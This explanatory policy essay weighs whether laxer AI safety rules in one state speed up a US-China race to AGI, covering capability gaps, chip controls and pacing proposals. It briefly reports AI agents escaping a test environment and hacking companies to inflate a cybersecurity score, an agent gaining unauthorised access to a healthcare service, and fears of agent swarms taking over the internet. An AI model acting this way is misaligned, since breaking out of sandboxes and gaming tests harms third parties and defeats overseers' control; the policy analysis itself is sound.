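# Whether Weaker AI Safety Constraints in One State Speed Up the Race to AGI, and What Governance Has to Do with It

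## The claim, its terms and where the competitors stand

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Companies in the United States and China, some of which have declared AGI their goal, are building ever more capable systems, and politicians and executives often call this a race. According to one common argument, if one state has weaker safety rules for its AI companies than other states do, companies and governments elsewhere will hurry or cut corners to keep up.

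Suppose two states, A and B, each have a company near the front of the field. A's law requires three months of testing before release for whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. B's law requires no such testing, and B's company releases each model the week its training ends. A's company might respond by buying more chips or by pressing its government to shorten the tests, and the government might agree. Or both might carry on as before, because B's company is short of chips and gains little from skipping the tests. Someone who expects A to become less careful in response to B has a reason to restrain B or bargain with it, while someone who doesn't will think B's weaker rules are a poor excuse for A to rush.

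American writers usually cast China as B. Whether China deserves the part is one of the things in dispute.

### Terms

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds models at or near the highest current capability. A safety constraint is anything that makes a developer test, delay, restrict or forgo a model to reduce harm. It may be a law, a published promise or a working practice, and these can differ in strictness. For example, a state may have a strict law that nobody enforces, and a company under no law may still test for months because its engineers insist on it.

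In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its standards because others have lowered theirs. The term often appears alongside "security dilemma", a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another and provoke a matching response. A security dilemma can arise without either state lowering its standards. If state A builds a huge data centre to defend itself against state B's hackers, B may see a bid for dominance and build one too, even though neither state has changed its safety laws.

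An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its parameters, the numbers set during training, are public. Users can also remove its safeguards, as the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), warned in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Open weights matter here because they carry one state's standards across borders. People in A can run B's model, whatever A's law requires of A's own company.

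### Four links

The claim joins four statements:

1. One state's safety constraints are weaker than those of others.
2. The weaker constraints make its developers faster.
3. Developers and governments elsewhere notice this advantage, or believe in it.
4. They respond by moving faster or taking less care.

People often offer evidence for one of these as if it proved another. A test may show that B's models answer dangerous questions more often than A's do. That suggests weaker constraints in B, but it doesn't show that B's company saved any time. And if A wrongly thinks that B has dropped its safety tests, that belief alone could lead A to drop its own, even though B is no laxer or faster than before.

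Evidence that close competition makes developers rush is not yet evidence that a rival's *laxity* does. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release sooner and skip prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The pressure in this account comes from the rival's closeness, so a careful rival three months behind would create it too.

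"Moving faster" and "taking less care" are different outcomes, although the formal race models discussed later often represent them with a single variable. A developer moves faster when it reaches a given capability sooner, and takes less care when it tests less, weakens its safeguards or releases something it would once have held back. A's company could double its spending on chips and keep every test, which would make it faster without making it less careful. If it instead dropped a test that ran alongside training and delayed nothing, it would be less careful but no faster. A's government could also pay for data centres and tighten its testing law in the same year. A run of quick releases is therefore weak evidence of falling standards. Moving faster is still risky, because it leaves less time for safety research and lawmaking even if every developer stays as careful as before.

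### The competitors in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the American field. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this was a record. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Tencent. Alibaba and Tencent are internet giants with other income, while Z.ai is much smaller, with 2025 revenue that CAISI put at $105 million. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek made the leading Chinese models in the 2026 measurements below.

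Europe's best-known contender is Mistral, in France. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on the capabilities index from the research organisation Epoch AI. That was level with an Anthropic model from October 2024 and 12 points below OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier. The score is old and has a wide margin of uncertainty, but it placed Mistral behind DeepSeek as well as the American companies.

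Most estimates measure the gap between the United States and China in months. They usually take a Chinese model's score, find the first American model that reached it, and count the time between the two. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so China is about three months ahead among models that anyone can download.

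Three months is at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI's data show Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December, a lag of six months. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the newsletter Interconnects cut its estimate from the "debated 6-9 months" to perhaps three to five. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months.

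Some doubt that the gap has narrowed for good. The writer Dan Wang still put the American lead at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the prospect of a nine-month gap caused by US export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

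Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are similar. The model scored 98.6% on a public set of hard school mathematics problems, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, it scored 41.7% and Opus scored 60.7%. Differences in percentage points are even harder to interpret, because the same difference could correspond to a lead of almost any number of months. Caixin Global (2026) reported, for example, that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart.

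The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exercises in exploiting browser flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in about 20. A minister who read only the Axios headline would have believed that China had caught up, and the claim's third link requires only that belief.

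The gap in cyber skills more broadly is somewhat larger than Raschka's three months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

All these numbers compare released models, so they could understate or overstate the gap. Raschka notes that American laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with models they didn't release. But Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories also seem to be starting to keep their best models closed, and if so, the best open-weight model understates China's capabilities. A gap of three to eight months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, with the low end for general ability and the high end for private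 tests and some kinds of hacking.

### Computing power

The two countries are much further apart in computing power than in model scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, says the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker. Wang puts the overall American advantage at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

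These ratios are uncertain because, according to the Taiwanese report, Epoch AI's research relies mainly on customs records, which smugglers try to avoid. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. Spending still suggests a US lead, as the official counts do. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

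For the claim about safety constraints, the shortage of chips may matter more than the gap in months. A developer that is waiting for chips gains little by skipping tests, so weak constraints don't necessarily speed it up. More computing power lets a developer run more experiments at once and, as AI takes over research work, use more AI researchers to run them. Parrack therefore thinks the United States has room for some pacing, which means deliberately slowing its frontier development.

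In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think that how the gap would change in that case matters more than how large it is today. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If the derived part is large, a slower American frontier would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, and a faster one would speed up their progress. Nobody has a good measurement of the split. Anthropic thinks the derived part is large, but it competes with the Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter export controls against them.

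### Whether China is racing for AGI

Some observers doubt that China is racing to build AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from 2025, says the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins came from American policymakers and think tanks, and calls the resulting arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. It argues that China's leading developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the army, working on civilian applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus have pushed Chinese developers to race "along other axes of progress". Wang sees a government that is intent on using AI in manufacturing and has avoided the talk of mass unemployment and catastrophe common among Silicon Valley's laboratories. Even Anthropic, which takes the opposite view of Beijing's ambitions, describes the state's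 AI+ Initiative as a programme for using AI across the economy and the government.

Anthropic argues that China is racing to develop AGI. It cites the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors, and notes that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories trying to build frontier AI. It adds that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This seems at odds with the Cairo Review's description of a purely civilian industry, though a civilian company can have military customers without sharing their aims.

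Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named it as his company's goal. These statements are hard to dismiss, and the companies' products are consistent with them. A company that wanted only factory software would have little need for general-purpose models that compete with the best American ones. The Chinese government's enthusiasm for robots isn't clear evidence against an interest in AGI either, since some Chinese researchers, according to the Hoover Institution essay, think that combining AI models with robots is a better route to general intelligence than refining the models alone.

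There is fairly good evidence that several Chinese laboratories want AGI, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese government has made it a national goal. The difference matters because, if the United States sped up its AGI development, a government that mainly wants better factories would have less reason to loosen its own rules than one that expects the first AGI to decide the balance of power.

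## The case that a laxer rival forces others to speed up

A government that expects the first AGI to decide the balance of power has reason to worry about a less careful competitor. This worry assumes that being first brings a lasting advantage, that a rival can gain time by skipping safety work, and that the rival will build the same dangerous systems even if others hold back. If so, a state that holds back alone gives up the advantage without making the world safer.

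Members of the Trump administration reason this way, and so do many people who want AI development to slow down. In response, some would drop rules to keep pace with the rival, some would cut off its supply of chips, and others want limits that bind every competitor.

### Why holding back alone looks pointless

A three-month lead could matter much more in AI than in most industries, where it brings a few months of extra sales, because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. If a leading developer's models make its research five times as fast, the leader does fifteen months' worth of ordinary research in the three months that a rival needs to reach the leader's old position. The rival then speeds up too and may stay three months behind, but the gap between what the two developers' systems can do is now far larger.

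Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to compound in a similar way, and thinks an army could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

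Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that if China led in AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026) quotes the passage in *The Race to What?* and finds that it skips steps between having the better model and winning militarily. A country would still have to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units before it could use the drones. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other used AI in more factories and hospitals, and first place on a leaderboard might last only until the next release. Anthropic itself is wary of the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. A temporary advantage could still matter a great deal in a war, but it is a weaker reason to take risks with the technology than a permanent one.

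Safety problems delayed training at two AI companies in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own and also paused. Both companies largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. A rival with enough chips could have ignored a similar incident and kept training.

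A numerical example can test the premise that restraint by one side achieves nothing. Suppose an American developer is three months ahead of a Chinese one, and whoever builds AGI first determines the outcome for everyone. Extra safety work would cut the chance that the American developer's AGI causes a catastrophe from 20% to 5%. The Chinese developer does no such work, so the chance for its AGI is 20%. If the safety work takes two months, the American developer still finishes first and the world faces a 5% risk. If it takes six months, the Chinese developer finishes first, the world faces a 20% risk, and the United States also loses the benefits of being first.

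According to Bauschard, Amodei similarly thinks that developers in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead and take the risks that American companies are trying to prevent.

The result changes if the developer that finishes second can also cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's escaped agents did damage without being the first AGI. If the two developers in the example each run an independent 20% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 36%. If the American developer alone cuts its risk to 5%, the chance falls to 24%, even if it finishes second. The United States may still lose the race by holding back, but doing so lowers the total risk.

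China may also be unable to win the race. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could slow down unilaterally, since the argument for a deal with China assumes that China would otherwise overtake it. With a lead of three to eight months, the United States probably could slow down for a short time. Whether it could do so for longer depends on how much of China's progress is copied from American models.

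A rival's laxity speeds others up only if at least one of them would slow down when the rival did. Amodei's rule meets this condition, because the slower China's developers go, the longer American ones can take. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the competitors would be safer if they slowed down together but anyone who slows alone loses. Taken literally, that comparison doesn't meet the condition, because each player in a prisoner's dilemma does best by rushing whatever the other does, so a careful rival would speed others up as much as a careless one.

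### Dropping rules to keep up

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at solving problems step by step. A week later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Sacks said it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not.

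In its simplest form, the argument is that the rule is a handicap because the rival has no such rule. But R1 can't have caused the decision that Sacks was defending, because Trump rescinded the order on the day R1 came out, and his party had promised to do so the previous summer. The Chinese model gave the administration a reason to be pleased with a decision it had already made.

By September 2026, the Trump administration was facing calls to slow AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Five days later, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Trump also played down the calls, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump's instinct in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown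 plan is a gift to China*.

A government can refuse to pause without dropping its rules, and Bessent's had not consistently dropped them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, points out that the administration had by then used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market for weeks, while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone. Bessent's stated reason for refusing was that China would not pause, so Chinese agreement might change his mind. The report notes this possibility but acknowledges that perhaps nothing would.

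In the numerical example, an American developer that matches its rival by skipping the safety work is sure to keep its lead, but the risk of catastrophe rises from 5% to 20%. Skipping the work can still be reasonable for someone who thinks the true risk is tiny, or that a Chinese victory would be about as bad as the catastrophe. Neither Sacks in his post nor Trump in his slogan makes that comparison.

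### Keeping the rival behind

Amodei took a different lesson from DeepSeek. Soon after R1 came out, he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to make models at or near the frontier. He said that whether it stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. On this view, the way to respond to a less careful rival is to slow it down, so that careful developers can stay careful without falling behind.

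In its May 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic calls on the US government to close loopholes in the chip controls, stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models and speed up the use of AI in democracies. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now. It bases this optimism on chip production, citing an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper also quotes a Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge".

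In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for using the lead to study current models, which can deceive, cheat and hack. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He believes that an extra year or two of study now, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He fears there is little time, since within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet.

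The delay of a year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the present American lead. If developers in democracies may slow down only by as much as they lead, he can't have that delay unless the lead grows or China slows down too. The lead Anthropic hopes for would be about long enough. This explains why his essay about slowing down also calls for chip restrictions. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urges Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

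Sacks and Amodei agree that American companies can't ignore what Chinese ones do, but Amodei wants stricter rules at home. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes mandatory testing by outsiders. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, automated AI research and loss of control (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions when no one can reliably correct or stop it). The government could then block a model that failed. Such a law would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. By his reasoning, that is tolerable as long as the American lead is big enough to absorb the delay.

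But a lead over China doesn't make anyone use the extra time for safety. American laboratories also race one another, so OpenAI would still feel pressure to hurry if Google were two weeks behind, even if DeepSeek were two years behind. The first two steps of Amodei's plan try to address this. Each frontier developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Anthropic has committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

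The agreement among companies is harder. Competitors who jointly hold back their products may break antitrust law, so they need the government's help, and Trump has shown no interest in giving it. A major developer that defected might well be American, and Anton Leicht warns in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that one such defection would leave the world facing almost as much risk as before.

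In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory audits and evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thinks an outright halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Anthropic's revised safety policy follows similar reasoning by making some of the company's promises depend on what competitors do.

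### Binding every competitor

If slowing down alone is too risky for anyone, an obvious remedy is for everyone to slow down together. According to Axios, on June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI followed within days. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that the company had proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

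AI lab employees took up the idea in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found senior executives among the signers. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the petition, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The petition had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September.

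Support for the lab employees' open letter varied by company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count that compared signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was notably absent.

The petition asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It says that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, without accusing China or anyone else of being lax. The signers thus accept that restraint by one competitor fails, but in their account competition creates the pressure even if nobody's standards are especially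 low. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as likely to kill everyone, complained that the text played down the danger. Its vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, since people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risk was or when to act.

The tools matter because under any agreement to slow down, a developer that trained in secret would gain the time the others had given up. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, says the science of checking compliance is at an early stage and nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Washington can at least impose chip controls without China's consent.

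Amodei's third step is to attempt coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". The Center for American Progress is more hopeful. It argues that Washington and Beijing don't need to trust each other to coordinate, because an uncontrollable AI would threaten both. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, which a rogue system could endanger by causing chaos across the country. The think tank suspects that Beijing believes it has its own laboratories under control and is more afraid of an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing sees the United States as the laxer rival.

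The think tank had five proposals for the US-China talks in September:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
- a regular working group on pacing;
- a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on how to align and control AI;
- a statement on loss of control by both presidents.

The proposal to publish research is an exception to the rule that one-sided restraint is pointless. If American laboratories published their methods for controlling AI, Chinese developers could use them, which would make the United States safer even if Chinese laboratories published nothing. The report limits the proposal to alignment and control research to avoid giving away other technology.

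### What the talks produced

Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, and their governments planned a follow-up dialogue on AI, with Bessent leading the American delegation. The American aims were modest: to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and, as a suggestion, to have laboratories in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

In a speech opening the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, Xi had already said that AI must always stay under human control, according to the Center for American Progress. China's terms for the talks seem to have appeared in a post from the state broadcaster, CCTV. CCTV wanted the two governments to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and it wanted the United States to prove that any rules would bind its own companies, for example through third-party audits.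 The Center for American Progress thought the second condition was nearly met, because Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028.

Xi visited the United States in late September. The White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, similar to the think tank's red phone, and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei applauded these steps in a footnote to his November essay. Axios reported in September that the two countries had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

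A hotline helps once something has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit how fast a company may train its next model. The September results are some evidence that China is willing to discuss AI safety, but they give an American developer no assurance that its Chinese competitors will slow down if it does.

### Chip controls and Beijing's trust

Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety, but he also wants to deny it the chips it needs to compete. The second aim can easily discredit the first in Beijing, because an American company is warning that AI is dangerous while its chief executive recommends measures that would hold back its Chinese competitors. A Chinese official who already suspected that safety was a pretext would find support for that suspicion, and an editorial in the state-run Global Times did dismiss Amodei's essay as an attempt to contain China. In an Associated Press report carried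 by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States restricts China's computing power while seeking its help on frontier safety.

The harm could go beyond a failed negotiation. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* contains the criticism that Amodei ignores the security dilemma and that his hostility towards China makes an arms race more likely. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. They could see a two-year American lead as a limited time in which to act. Chip controls would then have given safety researchers more time but also brought a crisis closer.

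Anthropic replies that safety talks with Chinese experts, which it supports, are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead. Leicht and Singer suggest a reason for patience that doesn't depend on an American lead. They think Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects geopolitics and may change as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Another defence is that the controls give the United States something to bargain with. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development to obtain a slowdown that binds both countries. This makes better sense of the combination than Anthropic's reply does, because it gives Beijing something to gain by agreeing.

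The two defences are hard to reconcile, however. Controls are useful in a bargain only if Washington is willing to relax them, and relaxing them would shrink the lead that Anthropic wants to preserve. In November Amodei was still calling for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The United States would then have to offer something else, and China would have to accept a slowdown that kept it behind.

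## The case that fear of a laxer rival does the damage

Some writers think the belief that a rival is lax about AI safety is more dangerous than the rival itself. They argue that Americans often believe this about China on poor evidence, and that companies opposed to regulation stand to gain from encouraging the belief. If they are right, the United States could cause the carelessness it fears by rushing to stay ahead of China.

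### Race rhetoric

In July 2017, China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. By that November, Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had written *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), in which they treated the growing talk of an AI race as a hazard in addition to those of an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict could grow, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions.

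Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a stronger claim in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. If so, American developers are hurrying because of one another, and China's safety standards have little effect on their pace.

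Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors later traced who had spread the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on their work, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions from the government to compete. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has even used the race with China to argue against rules on copyright.

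The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms". A commercial motive doesn't make the firms' warnings false, but the warnings are little evidence about China either way, because a company that sells AI to the Pentagon would warn about China whether or not the warning was justified. Companies also use the goal of beating China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them.

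The evidence about China itself is more useful. Transformer points out that the government's AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI, and that the five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. Beijing also hasn't centralised the country's computing power, as a serious state-led AGI project would require. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but it doesn't rule out a race among companies, since American companies are plainly racing even though Washington hasn't centralised computing power either.

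### *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

A critic of the race argument doesn't have to deny that there is a race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts for the sake of argument that states are competing, and asks whether dropping safety rules would make the winner more secure. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its advocates think each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and regulate afterwards. He attributes three assumptions to them:

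- Durable lead: a country can turn a burst of speed into an advantage that rivals can't quickly erase.
- Low drag: rules slow developers so much that removing them brings a real gain in speed.
- Net security benefit: reaching the frontier first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of deploying AI with few safeguards.

Abiri cites how quickly Chinese models caught up as evidence against a durable lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power at the time and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3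 billion. Abiri attributes this to the spread of AI know-how through falling costs, open models, security breaches and researchers who change jobs. A Lawfare essay also describes AI knowledge as "leaky" and adds that the competition has no finish line.

These figures make the American lead look more fragile than it was. Scores on a test with a maximum mark must converge as both countries' models approach it. Measured in time, the lead has lasted better, averaging seven months from 2023 to 2025 in Epoch AI's data. A developer can stay ahead for years even if its rival matches each advance a few months later. Abiri is right that no single capability stays exclusive for long, but a steady lead of several months could still be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. He answers a version of this worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the history of arms control, including the Chemical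 Weapons Convention, but chemical weapons can't speed up their own development as AI might.

Abiri responds to the concern that regulation slows companies down by arguing that well-designed rules can save time. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Financial companies that tested products under a British regulator's supervision reached the market 40% faster than those that applied in the usual way. But both examples compare one kind of regulation with a slower kind, while a frontier developer worried about a laxer rival wants to know how much time it loses compared with a company that faces no review at all. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be costly, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year.

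Abiri also argues that Chinese companies do face review. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and he calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI "largely a myth". He cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's example of ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, which waited about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. The example is good evidence that China has rules, but it weakens Abiri's claim that oversight causes little delay, because six months is about as long as the whole American lead. He adds that most leading Chinese models cleared a later version of the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised.

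Abiri's evidence also includes signs that China is lenient. Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft of the 2023 rules, and he quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a "short-term competitive advantage" over European and American ones. He shows that China regulates AI, but not whether it does so less strictly than the United States.

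He writes most about the claim that speed brings security. He argues that in the near term, labels showing where an image came from, disclosure requirements for online platforms and legal liability make disinformation harder to spread, and a country that drops them helps hostile propagandists. Over the next few years, AI may help more people build biological weapons, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to help with this. In the longer term, people may be unable to correct or shut down a misaligned AGI, so they would have to find its faults before deploying it.

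Abiri also disputes the argument that democracies must build AGI first so that it reflects their values. An authoritarian state could acquire the winning system and modify it, he argues, so a country that neglects security in order to win may end up building AGI for its rival. He responds to the claim that safety researchers need the newest models to study by saying that mandatory tests and staged releases would still give them access. He cites genetic engineering as a precedent, since scientists in that field paused some experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and then resumed their work under safety guidelines.

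Abiri's argument is strong against David Sacks, who defended scrapping an American safety rule on the grounds that China had no equivalent. It is weaker against Dario Amodei, whom Abiri also criticises for framing AI as a race. Amodei wants compulsory testing at home and chip controls abroad, so he can accept nearly everything Abiri says about the value of regulation and still fear a Chinese lead.

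### "But China"

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Madeline Carr complained of a "China-shaped hole" in his plan, under which American companies and democratic governments would set standards first and seek China's agreement last. In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Carr (2026) argues that China already has much of what American executives are asking for, including security assessments, filings with regulators and government oversight. She concedes that China's assessments are not the same as having independent evaluators inside companies, as Amodei wants, but thinks they serve some of the same purposes.

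Carr's article reverses the usual roles and presents the United States as the laxer rival. She says it favours "minimally burdensome" rules and exports the resulting risks, and she cites an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to a state healthcare service in Australia.

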